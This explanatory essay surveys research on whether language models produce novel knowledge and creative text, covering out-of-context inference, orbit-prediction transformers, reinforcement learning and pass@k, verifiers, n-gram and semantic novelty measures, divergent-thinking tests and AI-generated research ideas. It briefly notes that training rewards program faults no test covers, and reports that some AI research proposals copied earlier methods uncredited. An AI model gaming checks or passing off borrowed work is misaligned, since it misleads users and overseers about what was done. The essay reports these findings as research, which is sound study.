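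City 50337 was Paris. Across five hidden cities, the trained models gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. They could often pick out a typical local dish from those of neighbouring countries as well. No document had named the city, and the training questions were all about distances and directions. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 failed, which is the opposite of what happens with reversals. (They did not let it think first, and a current model would probably do better.)

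Another task used biased coins. A model has to combine at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias directly. But from the probabilities they gave to the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. Models also worked out simple functions from pairs of numbers, defined them in code and inverted them. They struggled with more complicated functions, and did badly when the data mixed two functions without labels.

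I think a model could identify a hidden city but not reverse a sentence mainly because only the first helps with the training task. Once the weights treat City 50337 as Paris, all 5,045 training examples about it become easier to predict. Being able to name the director of "A Journey Through Time" makes no training sentence easier to predict if the name always comes before the title. If this is right, training favours conclusions that help predict the training data, and these are only a small part of what follows from the data.

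Other results fit this explanation. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour. After training on examples that agree with one source and contradict another, models also absorb more from the first source. The paper interprets this as abduction, an inference to a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Here the hypothesis is that the first source is reliable, which would explain why the examples agree with it.

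### Orbits without gravity

A model trained on orbits might be expected to find Newton's law of gravitation, because the law is very useful for predicting where planets will go. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the suns and planets into tokens, and trained the network to predict the next position. The network had 109 million weights and learned only from coordinates, not text. Its predictions were almost perfect even for solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

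Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict forces instead of positions. If it already kept track of masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, but its predicted forces were poor. They also used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fit these predictions. The program returned nonsensical formulas such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), with a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. When they replaced the network with a simple method that worked from the true masses and distances, the program found Newton's law every time.

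One objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around the sun, so the force can't be calculated from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues mostly addressed this by giving the network two true force values for every solar system in the test. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and its formula was wrong too.

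The network did not need the law because other regularities are enough for prediction. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses several decades before Newton explained them by a force. Someone who knows the ellipse and how the planet's speed changes along it can predict where the planet will be next month, but the ellipse doesn't help with the tides. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call the ability to do a task "instrumental knowledge" and contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which draws on a mental model with the same structure as the thing it represents. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten.

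Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the earlier experiment encoded positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and give each its own token. At the start of training, the network had no way to tell that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. With the previous 100 positions as input, their network learned Kepler's description of the orbit rather than Newton's, representing the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force much less precisely.

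They got Newton's by letting the network see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, the equation of motion is approximately

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

With so little information, the network can predict well only by computing the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A linear formula could then recover the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999.

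This shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but it is little evidence that one would discover them unaided. The researchers used their knowledge of Newton's law to choose a window of two positions and to find the force inside the network. The network with the longer window also made better predictions, so training that rewards only orbit prediction does not favor Newton's law over Kepler's. Newton's law is more useful because it also works on other problems, but the training included none of them.

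A model can also fail to apply a law that its training data does state. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although any of these models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation on request.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

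In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts instead of matching existing data, so it could in principle find something that the data did not contain. For mathematics and programming, a verifier usually scores the attempts by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running tests on the code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more often.

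They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has a pass@128 of about 92%. Now imagine a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Afterwards it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average scores are:

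| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16% | 58% | 96% |
| After | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt and worse if it gets ten.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion weights. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses explain little of this, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The researchers also read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while training on a stronger model's worked answers can add new ways of reasoning.

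Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a mechanism. In a common method, the model answers the same problem several times. The training program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0 and compares it with the group's average reward r̄, using the standard deviation σ as the unit:

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ

If one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others has about −0.4, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve.

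In their tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then picked twenty problems at the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these, and continued with reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. The result supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning, since the new ideas came from a teacher. But the models were tested on other problems, so they had learned more than the sixty or so solutions they were shown.

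Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can gain new skills without a teacher, using reinforcement learning to combine skills it already has. Their model first learned invented operations on strings of letters, then practised applying two of them in a row. Afterwards it could apply longer chains than it had practised.

Combining steps matters because improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time, even though the training has only made it use its existing abilities more often.

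In 2026 the disagreement is mostly about what should count as a new ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning on small open models mainly makes them more reliable at what they could already do, while hints, longer training and practice in combining skills can extend their abilities. The answer also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, because with enough attempts even random tokens would produce every proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The models in these tests were far smaller than the leading ones, which have proved open conjectures. Those proofs are hard to explain as something the same models would occasionally have written before reinforcement learning.

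### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model writes a hundred versions of a program for a new type of chip. Each version may consist entirely of familiar parts, but nobody has run them, so no text records which is fastest. A computer can run and time all of them. The model can then read the timings in its prompt and use them for its next attempt, or reinforcement learning can use them to update its weights. Either way, the model gains information that was in no human text.

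A single yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. If an attempt is correct with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is one in a thousand, because the verdict is then nearly always "no". When p is zero the verdict carries nothing, which is why eight wrong answers out of eight teach a model nothing. A rare "yes" is worth much more than the average suggests. Picking out the one correct answer among a thousand equally likely ones provides about ten bits.

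How much of this is new to people depends on the verifier. In much of the research on mathematics, the verifier compares the model's result with a human-written answer key, so only the route to the answer can be new. A proof checker needs no answer key. The axioms already determine whether a proof is valid, but they are little help to anyone who hasn't done the work of finding one, just as the number in an RSA public key determines its two prime factors but is little help in finding them. A laboratory measurement goes further, because its result may not follow from anything people have written.

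A model that checks its own answers gets no outside information. When Gemini searched its memory for Dominic Mullins, it could retrieve only what training had put there. An outside verifier also has weaknesses, because it checks only for what its designers thought of. If no test covers a fault in a program, the program passes and training rewards the fault.

Many questions have no such verifier. Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts and computations, which can be checked against a correct answer, from matters of taste, which are hard to measure objectively. No program can verify that a poem is good or that a new concept will be fruitful. Developers have to rely on people's judgement of such outputs, or on models that imitate that judgement.

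## How is the novelty of a text measured against the training data?

With invented facts, researchers know exactly what the training texts stated. With an ordinary story or essay, they have to compare the output with everything the model read, and the simplest way is to count word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n words in a row. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that occur nowhere in a reference corpus, ideally the training data:

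noveltyₙ(text) = (n-grams of the text that are not in the corpus) / (all n-grams of the text)

Suppose the whole corpus is "The cat slept on the mat" and "The dog slept in the sun", and a model writes "The dog slept on the mat".

| n | n-grams in the sentence | Not in the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | none | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | "dog slept on" | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | "the dog slept on", "dog slept on the" | 67% |
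| 5 | 2 | both | 100% |

The sentence scores 0% at n = 2 and 100% at n = 5, so a novelty score means little unless n is stated. The measure also doesn't account for meaning. At n = 2, "A hound napped on the rug" scores 80%, although it describes much the same scene as the model's sentence, and the jumbled "Mat the on slept dog the" scores 100%.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues applied the measure to language models in 2021. They found that GPT-2 sometimes copied long stretches of its training data and had trouble staying coherent where its wording was most novel. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues found that models' text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four words but more novel for shorter ones.

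### Searching trillions of words

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) looks up n-grams using a suffix array, the kind of sorted index that OLMoTrace searches. This avoids the need for a table of every n-gram in the corpus with its count. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences alone would take up 28 terabytes, and tables for longer sequences would be far larger.

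Their toy example is the string "aabaca". If we start reading at each of its six letters in turn and sort the results, we get:

a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

The entries that start with "a" now form one block of four, so "a" occurs four times. To count a phrase, a program only has to find the first and last entries of its block. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list and keeping the half that contains that entry. Even with five trillion tokens, this takes only about 42 halvings for each entry. The index needs seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues' program counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

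They also used the index to build a program very close to a literal cache. To predict the next token of a document, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus and looks up what came next there. They tested it on human-written documents, after removing texts that overlapped heavily with these documents from the corpus. It predicted 47% of the tokens correctly, and over 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at completing long words and common phrases but poor at recalling facts. People evidently repeat one another's wording a great deal, so overlap between a model's text and the web means little until we compare it with the overlap for human text.

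### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, made this comparison with a measure that they call the Creativity Index. It asks how much of a text somebody could assemble from snippets on the web. For a given length L, they find every sequence of at least L words that the text shares with the corpus. The words that lie outside all of these sequences are the unique ones, and the index adds up their share over a range of lengths:

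Creativity Index = Σ uniq(text, L)

In the example with the dog, "the dog slept" and "slept on the mat" both occur in the corpus. At L = 3, they cover the whole sentence, so no word is unique. At L = 4, only the second snippet is long enough to count, so two of the six words are unique. At L = 5, all the words are unique. Over these three lengths, the index is 0 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 out of a possible 3.

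Lu and colleagues gave five models the opening sentences of novels, poems and speeches, then compared the continuations with human writing by checking both against 900 million web documents. If a human text was itself online, they removed any document that copied or quoted it. The human texts scored 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches, or 66% higher on average. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no measurable difference. When near-paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102%. The models' matches also came from fewer documents, with about 13 covering half of a model's text compared with about 41 for a human text.

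The models dated from 2020 to 2024. The human texts were published books, popular poems and famous speeches, so the study does not show how models compare with ordinary writers. It is also unclear how far the index measures creativity. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, but a text full of typing errors would presumably also score very high.

### Expert writers and rare phrases

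In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers whether rare wording is creative. The writers read 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction, and 50 passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2. The models were given a one-sentence summary of a human passage and told to write in its author's style. Three writers read each passage.

A program highlighted about half the phrases in each passage, leaving out those with the least novel wording. For each highlighted phrase, the writers judged whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel, meaning surprising or original. A phrase counted as creative only if a writer said yes to all three. Writers could also mark creative phrases that the program had not highlighted. Including a small follow-up on newer models, the study collected 8,618 ratings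 of highlighted phrases.

To score the n-gram novelty of a phrase, the researchers used the lookup method from *Infini-gram* on the training data of the two open models, which came to 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. The method gives each token a probability. If "the bottom of the" occurs 1,000 times in the data and "heart" comes next in five of them, "heart" has a probability of 0.005. (The program would use a longer match if it found one.) The score for a phrase of N tokens is its perplexity:

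perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A phrase in which every token has a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and rarer wording has a higher one.

Writers were more likely to find a phrase creative when its wording was rare. The odds nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the perplexity. But in the quarter of the data with the highest perplexity, about 91% of the judgements were still "not creative", and 79% of the phrases were not judged creative by any writer. The 91% is weaker evidence against the measure than it appears, because the writers seldom found anything creative and rated highlighted phrases as novel only 7% of the time.

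The measure also misses creative phrases made of common words. A quarter of the phrases that writers found creative had below-average perplexity. One was "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen". The wording is ordinary, but the phrase was surprising because it interrupted an innocuous description of a date. A program that looks up phrases one at a time cannot detect surprise that depends on context.

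Rare phrases made sense in context as often as common ones in the human passages, but less often in the models' passages. Each standard deviation increase in perplexity lowered the odds that a phrase would fit its context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo 2, the newer and larger model. The same tendency appeared in the follow-up, which used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it was too weak to rule out chance. For all four models, the odds that a phrase was creative were between 50% and 59% of those for the human passages. The human passages came from *The New Yorker*, which is a high standard, and the models wrote from a one-sentence summary.

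GPT-5 described blessings spoken "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", one of its phrases that failed in context. Such phrases are easy to produce because nearly all possible word sequences are both new and meaningless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. A corpus of five trillion words can contain at most one in sixty billion of these, and the rest would all count as novel. A model can therefore raise its novelty score just by choosing less probable words, without limiting itself, as a good writer does, to the few that fit. Liu and colleagues found that when models sampled tokens more randomly, the text they produced matched the corpus over shorter stretches.

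Saakyan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a judge. It was much better than chance at finding phrases that writers had called novel, but poor at finding phrases that made no sense in context. On a separate set of passages, its novelty scores were slightly better than the Creativity Index at predicting which of two passages expert writers preferred. Both predicted these preferences to some extent, so rare wording is still a weak sign of quality.

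### Comparing meanings

A model that changes every few words of a Wikipedia article can get a high score for n-gram novelty without adding anything. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. We can think of each list as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The semantic novelty of an output y is its distance from the closest document d in the training corpus C:

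novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

where φ(y) is the embedding of y. If the closest document has a cosine of 0.9, the novelty is 0.1.

In practice, the researchers cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens and retrieved the 100 chunks closest to each output. A slower and more precise program then compared pieces of the output, between 50 and 500 tokens long, with those chunks. The raw similarities are hard to interpret, because even human text that is certainly not in the corpus resembles something in it, and how closely depends on the subject and the length. So they divided each score by the median score of human texts of the same kind:

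calibrated similarity = raw similarity / median raw similarity of human text

A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as new human writing is. A higher score means the output is closer, and so less novel.

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models from Hugging Face, and indexed all of their training text. When the models continued 1,000 tokens of human text, they scored close to 1. When they wrote without any context, their text was closer to the training data. For questions from three benchmarks, the researchers kept only answers that passed a quality test, since nonsense is also far from everything in the training data. Among these, answers from the SmolLM2 model with 360 million weights were more novel than answers from the one with 1.7 billion. Models further trained to follow instructions gave more novel answers than those without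 this training.

The evidence for the result on model size is weak. The smaller base model solved only 40 of the mathematics problems and the larger one 394, so their correct answers were mostly to different questions. With a second set of human answers for the calibration, the order of the two instruction-trained models reversed on one benchmark. The largest model in the study is also very small by current standards.

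The result on further training held after this change, but one of the study's examples shows how it could be misread. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51, which makes its answer far more novel. The study counts both answers as correct. But the benchmark, which tests common misconceptions, lists the answer as gum passing through the digestive system, so the more novel answer is closer to the misconception. It is also several times longer, and a very short answer is more likely to have a close match somewhere in a large corpus.

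Lu and colleagues had found the opposite effect, with training on human feedback lowering the Creativity Index by 30%. The drop was only 9% when paraphrases counted as matches, so much of it seems to come from models converging on a particular style. One study tested stories by large models and the other tested benchmark answers by small ones, so both results could be right. Whether further training makes a model's text more or less novel may depend on whether we measure wording or meaning.

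### Surprising metaphors

Researchers can also measure novelty with a language model, without searching a corpus. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is also the penalty used in training. Few models would give a high probability to "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced", a sentence from A. S. Byatt's novel *Still Life*. If surprisal measures novelty, it should be higher for fresh metaphors like this than for worn ones such as "attack an argument".

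Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, tested this on 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Volunteers or paid online raters had earlier scored the words for novelty. The correlation between surprisal and these scores was moderate, between 0.29 and 0.42 for ten models, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The smaller models in each family agreed better with people than the larger ones, but on two small sets of specially constructed sentences the larger models agreed better.

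Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found a likely reason for the odd result. A word's rarity, regardless of context, predicted the ratings better than surprisal did, with a correlation of 0.66. They also followed one small model through training and found that its surprisal correlated best with the ratings, at 0.62, after only 128 steps. At that stage, its surprisal was nearly equivalent to word frequency, with a correlation of 0.95. With further training, the correlation with the ratings fell to 0.45.

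The probability a model assigns to a word used metaphorically partly reflects how rare the word is. This is a problem for measuring novelty by improbability, because a rare word can appear in a familiar metaphor, and Byatt used the common word "danced" in a new one.

### Counting every possible answer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing a small world in which they know every training example and every valid answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with tasks that imitate simple kinds of creativity. One is based on jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke works because "sneakers" is connected with both shoes and spies, and its writer has to think of the punchline before the question.

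In the artificial version, there are five "parents", each with 500 "children". A valid output names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The model never sees a list of who belongs to whom, and has to pick this up from examples. There are about 1.25 million valid outputs and 50,000 training examples, so the model has plenty of room to produce new ones. The researchers measure what they call algorithmic creativity:

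algorithmic creativity = (different outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

In one illustration, a model produces eight outputs. Three are invalid, two copy training examples and one repeats an earlier output. Only the remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 25%. Unlike n-gram novelty, this measure excludes nonsense.

Researchers trained Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, in two ways. The first was ordinary next-token training. The second also made the model predict the whole output at once, without seeing the earlier parts of it. On this task the second method scored up to about five times higher, mainly because the model with ordinary training copied far more of its training examples.

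The researchers think this happens because, in ordinary training, the model predicts the parent after seeing both children, so it only has to look up which parent they share. This does little to teach it to choose a parent first. If it doesn't choose a parent first, it has to learn which children can follow which other children, and there are 5 × 500² = 1,250,000 such pairs. A model that did would need to learn only the 5 × 500 = 2,500 links between parents and children. Ordinary training worked better when the researchers moved the parent to the front of each example, which supports this explanation.

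This gives some support to critics who blame next-token prediction for a lack of originality. But the disadvantage is lower efficiency, and the researchers expect it to shrink as the training data grow. They also did not let the model write anything before its answer, whereas a current model can write "sneakers" in its thinking and then work backwards to the spies. Every valid output in this task is a new combination of known links, which is the third of the five levels of novelty. The researchers deliberately left out what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformative creativity, which would be closer to a new concept.

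### New wording and new knowledge

Methods that search a corpus don't work properly on the leading models, because their training data are secret. If the corpus lacks a text the model was trained on, a passage copied from that text looks original. Lu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem for GPT-4 by comparing its stories with text from three other models, on the assumption that models with similar training data repeat similar patterns. Human stories scored 30% higher than GPT-4's on this test. But models may resemble one another in style for other reasons, and human writing can be expected to look less like machine writing than GPT-4's does.

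Even complete access to the training data would not show whether an output is true. "7,919 is divisible by 13" may well occur in no corpus, and it is false. A new truth can also come in familiar words. People had written "the Riemann hypothesis is true" many times, as a conjecture or an assumption, before Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, so the sentence was not novel by any of these measures when it became a theorem. The proof was novel, but its distance from the corpus could not have shown that it was correct, because a faulty proof of the same length could have been just as far away. Landymore reports that the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library confirmed the proof.

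Measuring a text's distance from earlier texts also cannot distinguish a useful new concept from nonsense. When it was first written, "a number less than nothing" was a rare combination of common words, just like the nonsensical "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". People learned that negative numbers were useful by calculating with them.

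## Are language models less creative than people?

Phrases like "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" fit Kant's term "original nonsense". In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he describes genius as a talent for making things that no existing rule could have produced. Originality is its first property, but because nonsense can also be original, a work of genius must also be an example that other people can learn from or judge by. Psychologists now define creativity much as Kant defined genius, combining originality with effectiveness or aptness. Whether language models are less creative than people therefore depends on how well a test measures aptness as well as novelty, and also on whether we compare a model with an average person, a gifted one or a crowd.

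### Genius, combination and transformation

Kant allowed genius only in the fine arts. He thought Newton could have shown other people every step from the first elements of geometry to his greatest discoveries, so that a diligent student could learn them all. Homer could not have shown anyone how his ideas came together, because he did not know himself. For Kant, a great scientist therefore differs only in degree from a hard-working imitator. Few people would agree today, but his view means that a critic who says models lack this kind of genius has not shown that they can't do science. A theorem with a proof that a computer can check is like Newton's discoveries, because every step can be shown. In the arts, it takes a long time to test for genius in Kant's sense, because other artists first have to take the work up as an example.

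Margaret Boden divides creativity, in both art and science, into three kinds. People can combine familiar ideas, as when a poet compares time to a thief. They can explore a style or a set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue or a chess player finds a new opening. Or they can transform the rules and so have ideas that were impossible before, as geometers did in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Transformation is the closest to a new concept, but nearly all the tests that compare models with people measure combination or exploration.

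### Does creativity require freedom?

In *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, Carchidi argues that people confuse creativity with productivity, the power to form new structures from given elements according to rules. He defines creativity as the use of that power in a way that suits the situation but that no identifiable stimulus causes. The idea goes back to Descartes, who thought that a machine might utter words when something acted on it, but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said. Noam Chomsky revived it in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as responses to stimuli. Chomsky objected that someone looking at a painting may say "Dutch" but could just as well say that it clashes with the wallpaper, and that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark.

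By this definition, nearly everyone is creative whenever they talk, and even a surprising theorem is no evidence of creativity. Carchidi accepts that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. He counts this as productivity, not creativity, because the model ran in response to an input and its output was a function of that input. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that models cannot find new truths.

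Carchidi argues that even agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act over many steps, pursue goals that people gave them and do nothing until an input starts them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents wrote over 120,000 posts within days and started a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered these agents and directed them to post on particular subjects, and the underlying software prompted them at intervals to continue. Carchidi adds that starting an agent with a random signal would not make it creative, because creative behaviour has to be appropriate as well as free.

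This argument applies different tests to models and people. It rests on our being able to predict from the input *that* a model will produce an output, but not *what* a person will say in response to a stimulus. But if we ask somebody a question, we can also predict fairly safely that they will answer. And if we show a model a painting and ask for a remark, we can't tell without running it whether the remark will be about the painter or the frame. We can predict even less from an agent's input. When Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week on genomics, its instructions could have specified little of what it would do on the fifth day, because that depended on what it had found by then.

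Carchidi could reply that the weights, the inputs and the random numbers still determine every step an agent takes, and that nobody has found anything comparable for human speech. Both points are true, but the second may only reflect how little we know about the brain, and Carchidi does not rule out a scientific explanation. There is still a real difference in initiative, because people often choose what to work on, whereas agents mostly work on what somebody has asked for. But initiative isn't what we usually mean by creativity, since we call Michelangelo's ceiling in the Sistine Chapel creative even though a pope commissioned it.

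### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, instead of creativity as a whole. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the distances between all pairs:

score = 100 × average of [1 − cos(word *i*, word *j*)]

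"Shoes" and "soccer" are close together, so they lower the score, while "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It compared answers from 100,000 English speakers, balanced for age and sex, with 500 answers from each of a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none scored higher than the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth of people scored higher still. The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature setting, which makes it choose less probable words more often. At the highest temperature, GPT-4's average score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

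If human scores follow a bell curve, that gap is small, because the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile and GPT-4 is at the 72nd. Ranking people by a single score also puts some of them in the top group by luck, while a model's average includes its worst lists. The same researchers had three of the models write haikus and film synopses, and by a related measure people's texts covered more distant ideas than the models' did. Those people were probably practised writers, though, and GPT-4 was the most advanced of the three models.

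A bigger problem is that the test rewards distance in meaning without checking whether the words are apt. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that no family of models, at any temperature, scored higher than a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary database. The test may still work for people, since they don't usually choose words at random and their scores agree with their results on other creativity tests, but a high score may mean much less for a model.

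Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". On this version, smaller model families often did best, while more advanced ones gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that further training makes models' answers more appropriate but less novel, though they did not test this directly.

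Size alone seems to help only up to a point. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the original test to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion weights. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. The curve they fitted to the word scores turns downwards at around 100 billion weights, but this is weak evidence of a real decline, because a curve of this shape has to turn somewhere and the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models.

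People's scores also depend on the test conditions. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas were as good as theirs or better. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* describes a replication in which some people got more time and better instructions. AI still did better on average, but its lead in best answers was significant only against people tested under the original conditions.

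### Research ideas before and after the work

Listing words takes a few minutes and has no use outside the test. Research ideas matter more, and experts can judge them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed human and language model ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas.

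The machine's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, running inside a larger program. For each topic, the program looked up related papers, had the model write 4,000 short ideas, and removed near-duplicates. It then expanded the remaining ideas into proposals and had the model compare them in pairs over five rounds. So the reviewers saw the best of thousands of attempts.

An idea that sounds exciting can fail when tested, so in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher picked preferred topics and then received an idea at random. Of the 43, 19 received a human idea and 24 a machine idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The scores below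 are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. After the work, the machine's ideas scored lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The experiment shows clearly that the machine's early lead did not last, but not that the human ideas were better.

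Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that some of the apparent novelty was borrowed. They told 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 machine-written research documents. They had generated 36 of these as new proposals with Si and colleagues' program, and the other 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what their systems could do. For 24% of the documents, an expert found that the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point or borrowed heavily from a few, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. The figure was 36% when cases where those authors did not reply were included.

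One proposal described a "resonance graph" for measuring how certain a model is of its answers. The method corresponded step by step to that of a 2023 paper, which called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. On the five levels of novelty, the proposal is a recalled fact in new wording. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed this, and the program's own plagiarism check, which rejected about 1% of proposals, also missed it.

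Gupta and Pruthi had no human proposals for comparison. Experts who expect plagiarism will presumably find some overlap in people's proposals too, and researchers often reinvent methods without knowing it. The 24% is therefore evidence that many of the machine's ideas were less new than they looked, but it doesn't show that people's ideas were any newer.

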